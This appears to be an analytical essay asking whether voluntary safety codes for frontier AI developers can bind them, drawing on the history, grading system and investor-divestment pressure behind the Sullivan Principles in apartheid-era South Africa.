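# Can a voluntary code backed by investor pressure bind AI developers to safety commitments? The case of the Sullivan Principles

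## What would it mean for a voluntary code to bind a company?

The Sullivan Principles were a code of conduct for American companies in South Africa under apartheid, the laws that enforced racial segregation there from 1948 to 1994. Leon Sullivan, a Black minister and civil rights leader on the board of General Motors, launched the code on 1 March 1977. Twelve large companies signed at first, when around 350 American companies had direct operations in the country, according to *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* (2023), a history of the code and of South African labour reform. The companies that signed promised to desegregate their workplaces, pay equal wages for equal work, train and promote Black employees, and improve workers' lives outside work. *The Sullivan Principles* (1977), from Quellen zur Geschichte der Menschenrechte, reprints the full text. A consulting firm rated every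 signatory each year, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *The Sullivan Principles* (1986), and some large investors sold their shares in companies that had not signed the code or failed to meet it.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made safety promises that also began without a law requiring them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known of these companies. There is no settled definition of frontier AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines it by capability and sets no threshold of computing power, while California's lawmakers set a threshold of more than 10^26 computing operations used in training, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

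Most of these promises are in safety frameworks, which are developers' own published policies on which risks they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the typical building block as an "if-then commitment", in which the company defines in advance both a capability and how it will respond if a model reaches it. Amazon's framework, for example, covers the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and the automation of AI research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve such documents that companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul.

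A voluntary code is a written set of standards that companies may sign but are not legally required to. A government mandate is a legal duty to meet a standard, and the state penalizes those who fail. The two can be combined. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The state can therefore now penalize a developer for breaking commitments whose details the developer largely wrote itself.

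Divestment means an investor, such as a pension fund, selling its shares or bonds in a company, while disinvestment means the company closing or selling its operations in a country, in this case South Africa. One does not necessarily lead to the other, and Kaempfer, Lehman and Lowenberg (1987) called the link tenuous in *Divestment, investment sanctions, and disinvestment*. Selective divestment means selling only the holdings in companies that fail a stated standard.

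An investor can put pressure on a company in two ways, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice in 1970. It uses exit when it sells its shares or refuses to fund the company, and voice when it stays and votes or negotiates for a change. Selective divestment combines the two, because the threat of exit gives the investor leverage in negotiations.

### Four ways a promise can bind

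A promise can bind a company through law, contract, financial pressure or reputation. These differ in who can hurt the company if it breaks the promise, and how.

A law binds a company without its consent. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974), an economist's essay on how strictly a society should enforce its laws, distinguishes duties people take on by agreement from those the state sets unilaterally and enforces with punishment. The punishment can still be small. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and the penalty applies when a developer breaches its own framework, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025).

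If a company breaks a contract, the other party can sue to enforce it. A lender or a large customer could write safety tests into its agreement with a developer. A promise that a developer only posts on its website has no such counterparty. Enforcement also depends on wording. Stigler pointed out that some promises, such as to be "creative, noble, or steadfast in crisis", are so hard to enforce that people either leave them out of contracts or enforce them only against flagrant violations. A promise to develop AI responsibly has the same problem, which a developer could avoid by promising to run a named test before release.

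A voluntary code can bind a company financially if the people who supply its money would stop when it broke the code. Customers may matter more here than investors. Kaempfer and colleagues found that companies active in South Africa did not seem to suffer from divestment pressure. They thought selective purchasing did have a direct effect, because cities and counties made such companies ineligible for contracts, which cut expected sales. They cite the investment bank Salomon, whose withdrawal from South Africa observers attributed partly to the threat of losing municipal underwriting business.

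Reputation is the most diffuse of these. Many people come to think less of the company, but the harm is serious only if they can act on that opinion. *Die Sullivan Principles (1977)*, a commentary on the code by the historian Möckel, describes two boycotts that illustrate this. Opponents of the Vietnam War called for a boycott of Dow Chemical, which made napalm, but it had limited success, largely because Dow sold few products directly to consumers. A later boycott of Nestlé over its marketing of baby milk targeted a company that households bought from every week, and it ended in much stricter rules on such marketing.

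### The test of a binding code

A voluntary code binds a company if the company does something burdensome that it would not have done without the code, and keeps doing it when its interests change. Full compliance alone doesn't show that a code is binding, because the company may have promised only what it was going to do anyway, or may drop the promise once keeping it becomes a burden.

The South African case shows how hard it is to establish even the first part. By 1983, some 146 companies had signed and had spent more than $78 million, an average of a little over half a million dollars each, according to the Heritage Foundation's *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles* (1984), a think tank's case against making the code compulsory. But the total includes spending that some companies would have chosen without the code. *An Exercise in the Art of the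 Possible* describes employers who needed skilled and semiskilled Black workers as manufacturing grew, and such employers had their own reasons to pay for training. The companies' accounts can't be used to determine how much of the spending was due to the code, because they don't show what the companies would have spent without it.

On the second part, the same history concludes that workplace codes and labour reforms were presented as serving Black workers, but that this commitment was upheld only when it became politically expedient. This is the pattern the test is meant to detect, but the conclusion covers the Sullivan Principles and a South African government commission together, so it is weaker evidence about the code alone.

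An outsider can therefore learn little from a good record in easy times. Stigler noted that offenders have a strong incentive to make very infrequent attempts at very large sums, because each offence adds to the chance of getting caught. A company that reasons the same way would keep its easy promises year after year and break the one that required a large sacrifice. Outsiders learn more from what a company does when compliance suddenly becomes harder, for instance when a rival is about to release a better model.

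### The compliance condition

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), the essay that founded the economic analysis of law-breaking, assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what they could get by doing something else. Stigler calculated the expected punishment as roughly the probability of punishment times its size, so a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters like a certain loss of $100. The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to keep a promise.

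If the company complies, it pays a cost *c* and receives some direct benefit *b*. If it breaks the promise, it saves the cost and forgoes the benefit, but runs a chance *q* that someone finds the breach and publishes it, in which case it suffers a loss *L*. Complying is therefore worth *b* − *c*, and breaking the promise is worth −*qL* on average. The company complies when the former is larger, which rearranges to:

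*c* < *q* × *L* + *b*

The benefit *b* counts only gains to the company, including any value its founders place on safety for its own sake. If safety tests prevent a disaster that the company would never have paid for, the public's gain is not part of *b*, however large it is. The probability *q* is the chance that a monitor (the body that collects evidence on signatories and judges whether they comply) both finds a breach and publishes the finding, since investors and customers can't respond to a finding they never see. If a monitor finds eight breaches in ten but publishes only half of those, *q* is 0.4.

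The condition also makes the test of binding more exact. The code changes what the company does only when *c* is larger than *b* but smaller than *qL* + *b*. When *c* is smaller than *b*, the company would do what the code requires anyway.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a developer has finished a model and publicly promised to run eight weeks of safety tests before releasing it. Each week of delay costs $15 million in lost profit, so *c* is $120 million. The tests also save the developer $20 million, *b*, by catching faults that would be expensive to fix after release. If the developer skips the tests and the public learns of it, business customers cancel contracts and investors demand better terms, for a total loss *L* of $400 million.

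Suppose outside testers expect access to the model and would probably notice if nobody called them, so that *q* is 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.5 × 400 + 20, or $220 million, well above the $120 million cost of keeping the promise, so the developer runs the tests. Now suppose the tests are internal and only a leak would reveal that they never took place. If *q* is 0.1, the right-hand side falls to $60 million, and the developer releases the model untested. Only *q* differs between the two cases, and the developer's decision changes where *q* equals (*c* − *b*) / *L*, which here is 100 / 400, or 0.25.

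| Invented case | *c* ($ million) | *q* | *qL* + *b* ($ million) | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside testers would notice | 120 | 0.5 | 220 | Runs the tests |
| Only a leak would reveal it | 120 | 0.1 | 60 | Skips them |
| Outside testers would notice, but a rival is about to release | 240 | 0.5 | 220 | Skips them |

The last row illustrates the second part of the test. A rival's imminent release doubles the cost of each week of delay, so a promise that held comfortably now fails, even though the chance of exposure is unchanged. The code would hold in that case only if *q* were above 0.55.

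On paper, a bigger loss could make up for a small chance of exposure. With *q* at 0.1, the developer in the second row would run the tests if *L* rose from $400 million to more than $1 billion. The maximum California fine for one violation would not be enough, since at those odds it adds $100,000 to the expected loss. In the formula, a given percentage rise in *q* has the same effect as an equal percentage rise in *L*. Yet Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity, and he added that no prominent theory explained why. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, reach a similar conclusion from a model of compliance with India's data protection law.

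There is a more practical reason for a voluntary code to concentrate on *q*. Nobody sets *L*, which depends on how investors, customers and staff react, but a monitor can raise *q* by looking harder and publishing more. The drafters of a code can help by writing promises that an outsider can check. If nobody can say what a breach would look like, *q* is close to zero however diligent the monitor is. When Sullivan spelled out his principles in 1978, he told signatories to remove all signs designating facilities by race, which a visitor could easily confirm. The principle he added in 1984 committed them to working to eliminate laws and customs that impeded justice, and Möckel observes that it remained completely unclear how anyone would implement or monitor it. Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness in AI safety frameworks, where vague commitments make it hard to determine whether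 a company has kept them.

The condition leaves out the company's option to leave the code openly. Suppose that the developer in the first row would lose $80 million in contracts if it announced that it was leaving. Complying costs it $100 million net of the benefit, so it leaves, even though it would not have cheated. In South Africa, companies could also leave the country. *South African Disinvestment* (Feigenbaum and Lowenberg, 1988) found that companies with a large proportion of their shares held by institutional investors were more likely to join fair-employment programmes and also more likely to disinvest. A frontier developer that wrote its own safety framework has an easier option than leaving a code or a country, because it can rewrite a commitment before it has to meet it.

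## How did the Sullivan Principles work, and what did they change?

General Motors invited Leon Sullivan onto its board after the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and a group of young lawyers demanded Black directors, according to *Monitoring Multinationals* (Seidman 2003). Sullivan attended his first meeting as a director some months later, in May 1971, when about 3,000 people came to Detroit for the company's annual meeting. An Episcopal bishop presented a resolution calling on the company to leave South Africa, the first of its kind at any company. Sullivan gave an impromptu speech on the moral issues and was the only director to support the resolution. It won 1.29 percent of the shares voted, and for the next few months the other directors turned their backs on him at meetings.

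Shareholders regularly lost such votes over the next twenty years because, as Seidman notes, company managements generally control enough shares to win. Sullivan slowly moved from demanding withdrawal to demanding reform. A wave of strikes from 1973 had drawn attention to working conditions in South Africa, and when he visited in 1975, American managers and a few moderate Black leaders urged him to ask companies to offer the same conditions there as at home. In January 1976 he invited the chairman of IBM, the chief executive of General Motors and 17 other executives to help him write a code.

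The executives insisted that the code require nothing that conflicted with South African law, according to Möckel, and the finished text did not contain the word "apartheid". *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* records that Mobil's president warned Sullivan in February 1977 that interfering in another country's affairs would invite "government-to-government confrontation". The code therefore did not challenge the job reservation rules, which kept skilled and better-paid jobs for white workers, or the pass laws, which restricted Black people's movement into the cities. It did not mention trade unions either, apparently because several important companies refused to accept a principle on them.

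Twelve companies, including IBM, General Motors, Citibank, Ford, Mobil and Union Carbide, were the first to sign the six principles of March 1977. A letter from Union Carbide the next month, which Seidman quotes, suggests that the principle on desegregation changed little in some places. Four of the company's six mines and factories had no racial signs, a fifth had taken its signs down about a year earlier, and only the sixth had removed any since the launch. One sign remained, on a women's toilet in the Johannesburg office, where the company had met resistance. Most of this record can't show whether the code was binding, because the company had acted before the code existed.

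### How the code became a condition of investment

The March 1977 text gave people outside the companies no reason to care who had signed, but events that Sullivan did not control changed that within months. On 16 June 1976 police had fired on a student demonstration in Soweto, the Black township outside Johannesburg, and set off a national uprising. By the spring of 1977 American students were occupying university buildings and demanding that their universities sell their shares in companies with South African investments.

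Harvard responded in 1977 with a policy of selective divestment, under which it would keep its shares in companies that could show they were promoting reform in South Africa. The policy required a way to identify these companies, and according to Seidman, the only one universities could find was the code Sullivan had released that March. Other universities followed over the next few years, and pension funds, cities and states eventually did too.

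Policies of this kind could be very short. The North Carolina Legislative Research Commission's *State Investments with South African Investors* (1986) reprints one from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, whose endowment board resolved in February 1985 to own no stock in companies operating in South Africa unless they had signed the code. The university's Greensboro campus went further in December 1985 and ordered its fund manager to sell its holdings in Cadbury Schweppes and Dun & Bradstreet because neither had signed. According to the Heritage Foundation, Dun & Bradstreet's chief in South Africa had said that the company integrated its operation before Sullivan wrote his principles and did not want a third party monitoring it. If so, the company lost an investor because it refused outside monitoring, regardless of how it behaved.

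The number of signatories grew from 12 to about 130 by 1982. Arthur D. Little, the consultancy that graded the companies, counted 128 in October 1984 and 178 a year later, plus three that were not American. Seidman's figure of 112 for 1985 counts only the signatories that filed a report that year. The other 66 did not have to report, mostly because they had just joined. Reid Weedon, who ran the grading at Arthur D. Little, thought many of the newcomers felt pressure from bills in Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More U.S. Firms Join Opposition to Apartheid*.

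Large companies found it especially hard to stay out. In 1985 Multinational Monitor, a magazine critical of the code, reported that all but two of the top 50 Fortune 500 companies doing business in South Africa, Boeing and U.S. Steel, had signed. It also named six companies that had not signed, and three of them, Kimberly-Clark, Bell & Howell and Chesebrough-Pond's, had signed by the time the next grades appeared. Loctite, a maker of fasteners, lost its place in the programme in 1983 over the compulsory fee, which its general counsel called "low-grade blackmail" in 1984. It was back on the list by October 1985, and so was Simplicity Pattern, which had complained that its South African business was too small to justify the cost. Their return is fairly good evidence that staying out had become difficult.

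Sullivan made the code stricter through what he called amplifications, issued in 1978, 1979, 1982 and 1984. In the first, reprinted in Quellen zur Geschichte der Menschenrechte, he told companies to set their lowest wages well above the local minimum living level and to support Black workers' right to belong to unions registered with the government. By the fourth, which Sullivan (1985) enclosed with a letter to a member of Congress, companies also had to support the right to join unregistered unions and protect workers from victimization for joining. They had to press other companies to follow the same standards, support Black workers' freedom to move in search of work, and "support the ending of all apartheid laws".

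In 1977, executives would not sign anything that conflicted with South Africa's apartheid laws, but by 1984 they had agreed to lobby against them. Sullivan had negotiated the wording of the lobbying requirement with the companies, and in the first year lobbying was optional and earned extra credit. Seidman argues that the code tightened only because activists kept rejecting it. Each version was an attempt to satisfy critics who wanted companies to leave South Africa altogether, and no version satisfied them.

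### How Arthur D. Little graded the companies

Task forces made up largely of middle managers from the signatories designed the reporting system during 1977. Companies would fill in forms about themselves, and the task forces planned to keep the answers private. The public would see only a combined report on the signatories' progress. Sullivan hired the consulting firm Arthur D. Little to compile it.

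A combined report was no use to Harvard, because an investor that wants to sell its shares in the companies that fail a standard must know which ones fail, and an average across all signatories hides that. Large investors asked for information on individual companies, and over time Arthur D. Little began to publish a grade for each one. In the compliance condition, this raised *q*, the chance that a breach comes to light, for every signatory whose own answers showed that it was doing little.

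The signatories, rather than any government, commissioned and paid for these reports. They paid Arthur D. Little about $18,000 a month through a body called the Industry Support Unit, and each report cost about $250,000. By 1985 each signatory contributed $1,200 to $8,400 a year, depending on its worldwide sales. The companies complained about the expense, and according to the Heritage Foundation, the paperwork alone cost some of them more than $100,000.

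A monitor funded by fees from the companies it grades has a reason to be lenient. Collective payment removed one form of pressure, because a company that disliked its grade could not hire a different grader, and it lost its place on the list if it stopped paying. In 1983 the programme lost 30 of its 146 signatories, many of them over fees or missing reports. The signatories had more influence as a group, through task forces that advised Arthur D. Little each year on what to ask in the questionnaire.

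The ninth annual report, which the North Carolina Legislative Research Commission reprinted in full, describes how the grading worked by October 1985. A new signatory wrote to Sullivan, paid its fee and did not have to report until the end of its first full financial year. It then answered a questionnaire, which the previous year had run to 55 pages and more than 100 questions. Companies that had fewer than 25 employees in South Africa, or owned less than half the shares in their subsidiary there, could choose a short version, but they could not earn the top grade if they did.

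Arthur D. Little first applied nine requirements that a company either passed or failed. Four concerned conditions at work: desegregated facilities, equal benefits, equal pay for equal work and a minimum wage. A fifth was freedom of association, the right to form and join unions. Three more required the company to tell employees about the code, tell them the company's grade and discuss progress with their representatives several times a year. The ninth was a review by outside accountants, which applied only to publicly traded companies that filled in the full questionnaire.

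The most exact requirement was the minimum wage. Two South African universities each calculated what a family of five or six needed to subsist, and signatories had to pay at least 30 percent more than one of these figures. The calculation allowed for only two pairs of underwear and three pairs of socks a year for a Black person.

Companies that passed then earned up to 60 points for educating non-employees, for training and promotion, and for community development. Some points depended on ratios, such as community spending as a share of payroll, or the share of supervisor and manager vacancies filled by Black, Coloured and Asian employees. ("Coloured" was the apartheid government's term for people of mixed race.) Arthur D. Little awarded the rest on its own judgement of what companies described. Scores on the full questionnaire ran from 1 to 53, and the grade boundaries depended on how the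 scores were spread.

| Grade, October 1985 | Meaning | Reporting units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Making good progress | 36 |
| IIA | Making progress, judged on the full questionnaire | 64 |
| IIB | Making progress, judged on the short questionnaire | 24 |
| IIIA | Needs to become more active: met the basic requirements but scored low | 18 |
| IIIB | Needs to become more active: failed a basic requirement | 4 |

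A reporting unit was one or more subsidiaries under common management, and 124 of the 146 units passed. Two further categories were for companies with no operations in South Africa and for new signatories that did not yet have to report. Seidman labels the grades differently, with III meaning "did not report" and IV a recent signatory. These labels may come from an earlier year, but they don't fit 1985, when a newspaper's *List of Signatory Companies by Rating Category* used the same three headings as the table. A company graded III had reported and done badly, while companies that failed to report were removed from the programme.

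Because Arthur D. Little scored companies against one another, the standard rose whenever they did more. If a company gave 2 percent of its payroll to community projects two years running while its peers went from 2 percent to 4, its score would fall. Weedon's staff saw this as an incentive for the whole group to improve every year. It also meant that managers could never be sure how much was enough, and they complained bitterly that the process was opaque.

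### What the auditors checked

Outside accountants had to confirm only four things: total payroll, total employment, how far the lowest wage exceeded the subsistence figure, and total spending on education and community development. Arthur D. Little did not expect them to judge whether facilities were actually desegregated or benefits equal. The companies reported everything else themselves. A South African manager stated how many vacancies had arisen, who had filled them and whether workers were free to join a union, and the answers usually went straight to Arthur D. Little in Massachusetts.

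Seidman writes that Arthur D. Little did no research of its own and never sought comments from unions, employee committees or the recipients of grants. This slightly understates the firm's contact with South Africa. Its staff visited every year, and Weedon inspected at least one plant, Loctite's, after a dispute over a failing grade. But the published method gave workers no chance to contradict an employer's answers. Seidman's complaint that the charts never defined "black" also fits the 1985 report poorly, since several of its tables count Black, Coloured and Asian people separately.

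The weakness was most serious for union rights. Seidman concludes that the monitors apparently never checked this principle. The 1985 report does list freedom of association among the nine requirements, and all 146 units passed. But to pass, a company only had to support ending discrimination against Black workers' union rights and acknowledge those rights, which it could do by stating an opinion. Hewlett-Packard, which had never recognized a union anywhere and argued that it should not have to start in South Africa, received a grade I that year.

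So publishing grades exposed companies that reported poor conduct much more than companies that gave false answers. A company that admitted to paying too little failed, but one that overstated its respect for unions was unlikely to be caught, because the people who could have corrected it had no part in the process.

Even this limited monitoring went further than other countries' efforts. Canada's code for companies in South Africa had a reporting procedure, but only one of 18 Canadian companies reported in the previous year, according to Arthur D. Little. The European Community required reports, but only Britain tried to enforce the rule, and nobody graded individual companies. Arthur D. Little had an interest in praising its own system, but the Canadian figure suggests that most companies will not report when no investor is waiting for the result.

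### What managers did to raise their grades

Many American parent companies tied the bonuses of their South African managers to the Sullivan rating. An officer of Reader's Digest in South Africa recalled that some top executives wanted the highest rating on moral grounds, but that all of them "needed the highest rating for business reasons". Seidman found that within about five years, managers had learned that the surest way to get the highest rating was to spend money on Black communities.

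Some signatories at first resisted funding community projects. One executive argued that "adopting" a township school would be counterproductive because so many Black employees objected to the government's restrictions on what such schools could teach. By the mid-1980s, signatories were competing to pay for classrooms and ambulances.

The scoring helps explain this. Training and promotion also earned points, but a manager could promote someone only when a vacancy arose and a candidate was ready. A donation needed only a budget, counted in full in the year the company made it, and was one of the few items that accountants confirmed. The 1985 results fit this explanation. Spending on community development roughly tripled that year to 25.6 million rand, and the working days that employees gave to such projects rose from about 12,000 to almost 47,000. The share of supervisory vacancies filled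 by Black employees fell from 26 to 18 percent.

Economic conditions may explain part of the gap between giving and promotion. The weak rand inflated the rand value of donations that parent companies made in dollars, and Arthur D. Little suggested that the recession had left employers with plenty of experienced white supervisors to choose from. But the recession should have made giving harder too, and giving still rose steeply.

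Seidman's total of $15 million for the companies' social spending between 1977 and June 1985 must be far too low. Community and education spending in the 1985 report alone came to 39.6 million rand, or almost $20 million at the exchange rate Arthur D. Little used. The signatories reported spending $22.4 million in 1983 and more than $78 million since the code began, according to figures cited by the Heritage Foundation. The total by mid-1985 was probably above $100 million.

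No one measured the effects of this spending. By 1985 the signatories had adopted 332 schools with some 232,000 pupils, but Arthur D. Little recorded the number of schools and the sums spent, not the pupils' results. Sal Marzullo, the Mobil executive who chaired the Industry Support Unit, wanted companies to earn points for qualified teachers as well as new classrooms. He called the questionnaire a "shotgun approach", with each company trying to collect as many points as it could. Weedon conceded that he knew no way to make the ratings foolproof, because he was "comparing apples and potatoes".

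The same scoring could be harsh on small breaches. Loctite received a failing grade in 1982 partly because it paid some employees $10 a month less than the minimum. The company said these were two partly disabled workers who had come with a business it had bought. According to Loctite, Weedon visited and agreed with how it had handled the matter, but did not change the published grade. Companies had two and a half weeks to contest a grade, and after that they had to wait for the next report.

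### What changed in the workplace

The clearest improvements were in segregation and the lowest wages. By 1985 every reporting unit but one stated that all its facilities were open to all races, and all but three paid the minimum wage. Outside rural areas, the lowest-paid employees earned on average 56 percent more than the subsistence figure, above the 30 percent the code required. Accountants checked the wage figure, which makes it more reliable than the claim about facilities.

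Evidence from new signatories gives a rough idea of how companies behaved before they joined the code. In 1985, several that did not yet have to report sent in trial questionnaires and scored between 2 and 16 points out of 60. One new signatory had to raise the pay of its lowest-paid workers by 25 percent to reach the minimum. That rise is about the best single piece of evidence that the code changed a company's behaviour. The low scores are weaker evidence because the points largely counted activities that the programme itself had encouraged. An employer that treated its workers well but did not do things like adopt a school would also have scored badly.

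The signatories were slow to promote Black, Coloured and Asian employees, who held 3 percent of their supervisory jobs in 1977 and 16 percent in 1993, a figure Seidman takes from the business ethicists Prakash Sethi and Oliver Williams. In 1985 these employees made up about 60 percent of the signatories' workforce. The rise cannot all be due to the code, because other employers also needed more skilled workers and the South African government relaxed the rules that kept Black workers out of skilled jobs. Many signatories also left the country between 1977 and 1993, so the two figures describe different groups of companies, and those still there in 1993 may have been more committed.

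Seidman found no evidence that the signatories narrowed the gap between average Black and white wages, even though every unit reported equal pay for equal work. A company could pay every labourer 500 rand a month and every supervisor 2,000, whatever their race, and still have a wide gap if almost all the labourers were Black and almost all the supervisors white. Only promotion would close that gap, and the signatories' training in 1985 did little to prepare for it. Black, Coloured and Asian employees made up 97 percent of those in training for unskilled and semi-skilled work, but only 34 percent of those in training for supervisory and managerial jobs.

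The main independent study, *Private Pressure for Social Change in South Africa* by the economists Bernasek and Porter (1997), examined employment growth, wages and advancement at a sample of signatories. According to Möckel's summary, it found that the effect on working conditions was modest at best. Arthur D. Little, by contrast, maintained that signatories generally paid the highest starting wages and that other employers complained of losing good workers to them. Union activists in the 1980s most often answered "The what?" when asked about the Sullivan Principles, and they saw no difference between signatories and other multinationals on wages, access for shop stewards or calling the police during strikes.

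Some workers knew about the code and used it. *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible*, which draws on interviews with former workers and unionists, describes how employees at Borg-Warner, Ford and Colgate-Palmolive used workplace reforms, and the promises their employers had made abroad, for their own ends. It also shows why the code is hard to credit with the spread of recognized Black unions. Four months after Sullivan launched the code, the South African government appointed the Wiehahn Commission to review labour law, and from 1979 the resulting reforms gave Black workers the right to be represented by state-recognized unions. American companies that negotiated with Black unions after that were partly responding to the change in the law.

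In a few cases, signatories also challenged apartheid directly instead of making improvements within it. One signatory sent its white employees to a technical college that admitted only white students. It told the government that it would withdraw them unless their Black, Coloured and Asian colleagues could attend, and a minister gave way. In the 1985 reporting year, signatories also negotiated with officials for 462 employees who had no right to live with their families in the cities. Of these, 343 got permission, but another 1,148 employees of signatories were still waiting.

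### Two verdicts on the same record

Sethi and Williams both took part in Sullivan's efforts in South Africa, and their 2000 history of the code is dedicated to him and has a foreword by him. They regard the code as a turning point, after which the public expected corporations to justify themselves on moral as well as economic grounds. But according to Möckel, they also judge that it fell far short of what was possible. In their view, it emphasized charity too much and asked too little of companies in core business decisions, such as whom to train and promote and which suppliers to use.

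They also criticize the monitoring. Sullivan let Weedon make most of the decisions about it, which they think damaged the code's credibility, and they attribute this choice to pressure from the companies. They suggest that Sullivan either did not see what weak auditing would lead to or wanted to avoid a fight because he expected to raise the standard later through public speeches. Their criticism is more persuasive because they admire the code and had reason to play this down.

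Seidman largely agrees with Sethi and Williams on the facts but draws a different lesson. Their criticisms point towards a better code with a stronger monitor, while she calls corporate codes "a feeble substitute" for national regulation and would rather see campaigners strengthen labour departments and unions. She thinks the companies accepted even moderate restrictions only because thousands of activists pressed large institutions for decades, in a cause with unusual moral clarity. A movement against forced overtime or late wages could not count on the same support.

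Activists at the time had a more basic objection, which better grading would not have met. They wanted to end apartheid, and a company with a perfect score still paid taxes to the government and could still sell to its army. The critic Elizabeth Schmidt called the code "corporate camouflage". Activists generally refused to discuss which companies behaved better, partly because they could not get the data and partly because they feared the detail would weaken public outrage.

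The code was a weak means of ending apartheid, as its own author came to agree, but it had some success in getting companies to spend money on things they had not chosen to do. Signatories raised their lowest wages and spent more than $100 million, and at least two that had left the programme because of its cost later rejoined. They did most where accountants confirmed the figures, and least on matters such as union rights, where the monitor relied on their word.

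### Sullivan calls on the companies to leave

By the mid-1980s Sullivan no longer thought a voluntary code was enough. In April 1985 he asked Congress to make it compulsory and to penalize companies that did not comply, including by denying them government contracts. The next month he publicly said that he would call on all American companies to leave South Africa if it had not abolished apartheid within two years. The South African government refused him a visa, and conditions there worsened, with a state of emergency from the summer of 1985. When the deadline passed in 1987, Sullivan withdrew his support for the code and told the companies to leave, arguing that their presence could now only count as support for the regime.

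Many companies had decided to leave before Sullivan called for withdrawal. About 350 American companies were doing business in South Africa in 1983. By December 1986, more than 70 large ones had left or announced that they would, and about 270 remained, according to the North Carolina Legislative Research Commission. Seidman's figure of 188 to 250 departures by late 1986 conflicts with these numbers. The companies' stated reasons included poor profits, unrest, new American sanctions and the slow pace of reform. General Motors and IBM, two of the first signatories, sold their operations on consecutive days in October 1986. Both had received the top grade a year earlier, but General Motors had not made a profit in South Africa since 1982. Both arranged to keep supplying their products to the new owners.

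The companies that stayed kept the programme going without Sullivan until 1994. Williams, who served on its board in those years, later wrote bitterly that the programme had lost its funding, independence and visibility, and had become essentially irrelevant.

Weedon told a story about one of the sales. The local managing director of an American subsidiary had worked to raise its grade from the bottom to the top. The day after he succeeded, the parent company announced it had sold the business to a South African conglomerate, which had no American university or pension fund asking about its grade. At their first meeting, the new owners told him to stop running the company "as a charitable institution" and to end everything he had started under the code.

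## How much of the pressure on Sullivan signatories came from government?

Many of the universities and pension funds that asked about Sullivan grades belonged to American states and cities. No government ordered companies to follow the code until September 1985, more than eight years after it began. But from 1982, state legislatures began to restrict which companies' shares public treasurers could hold, and some later restricted which companies public agencies could buy from. These laws imposed duties on officials, so a company did not break them by ignoring the code, but it could lose a shareholder or a customer because of them.

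### Private money moved first

Churches were among the earliest investors to press companies over South Africa. According to Seidman, the Episcopal Church's convention resolved in 1967 to use its investments to support social justice and to look into any linked to apartheid. In 1971 several Protestant denominations agreed to fund the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, which worked on how churches could use their shareholdings to influence companies. Employees also applied pressure. In October 1970 a Black couple who worked at Polaroid discovered that the company supplied film for the passes that Black South Africans had to carry. They told their co-workers, and Seidman credits them with forcing Polaroid to block its sales in South Africa.

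The campus campaign involved public money almost from the start. Two private institutions acted in 1977, when Harvard made the code a test for its holdings and Hampshire College sold its South Africa-related shares. Michigan State University, a public one, followed in 1978. Pressure from state universities is hard to classify as governmental or private. Their trustees manage public funds, but most were responding to the same student protests as Harvard, and usually no statute required them to sell.

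The largest known sums belonged to public institutions. The University of California authorized the sale of about $3 billion in 1986. At the end of 1985, North Carolina's treasurer held about $770 million in shares and $947 million in bonds of companies doing business in or with South Africa, according to the North Carolina Legislative Research Commission. Smith College, which is private, had sold $39 million in shares by October 1988. These are individual cases, and the richest private universities held far more than Smith, but state pension funds were big enough to matter to almost any company.

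### How states used the grades

In 1978 San Francisco resolved not to invest in companies doing business in South Africa. In 1982 Connecticut passed what the commission calls the first state divestment law of this kind. According to a resolution introduced in North Carolina's legislature in 1985, five states and the District of Columbia had such laws and 24 more states were considering them. By December 1986 about twenty states had a law or policy. By the end of 1989, 26 states, 22 counties and more than 90 cities had taken some form of binding economic action.

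Connecticut wrote the Sullivan code into its statute. The state could make new investments in a company operating in South Africa only if the company had signed the code and earned a grade of I or II from Arthur D. Little. The company also had to refuse to supply strategic goods to the South African government, police or military, and to recognize its employees' right to organize and strike. The state therefore required more than the code did, but Arthur D. Little graded only compliance with the code.

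Maryland's pension law was milder. For two years from July 1985, managers could not put new money into companies in South Africa unless those companies had signed the Sullivan code and were making progress under it. The pension board could keep its existing shares but had to vote them in favour of resolutions asking companies to adopt the code. In Hirschman's terms, Maryland combined voice with a limited form of exit.

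Other states gave no credit for a good grade. Massachusetts, New Jersey and Vermont barred their funds from investing in any company doing business in South Africa, so a company lost the Massachusetts pension funds as investors whether it had a grade of I or had never signed. Pressure from these states gave companies a reason to leave South Africa but no reason to improve their conduct while they stayed.

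North Carolina compared full divestment with selective divestment. A bill introduced in 1985 would have required the treasurer to sell all investments connected with South Africa. The treasurer, who opposed it, estimated the cost at $612 million, mostly for replacing those investments. In December 1986 a legislative committee recommended selective divestment instead. If that version had applied the previous April, it would have affected only five companies: Parker-Hannifin, which had not signed the Principles, and Borg-Warner, Monsanto, Raytheon and Tenneco, which had grades of III. By December Parker-Hannifin had signed, and the committee thought there might soon be no companies left on the list.

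The draft also had a loophole for new signatories, which received no grade in their first year. The committee decided that the treasurer could invest in them anyway, though it admitted in its report that nobody, including Arthur D. Little, would know whether they were behaving acceptably. Iowa's law also exempted new signatories, so a company could satisfy either rule for a year by signing and doing nothing else. This is a reason to be careful about treating the surge in signatories in 1985 as evidence that companies changed their conduct.

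### When the state was a customer

In 1986 Maryland passed a purchasing rule that put companies' sales to the state at risk. Any bidder for a state supply contract worth more than $100,000 had to certify either that it did no business in South Africa or that its operations there complied with the Sullivan Principles. An operation with 20 or fewer employees did not count as doing business.

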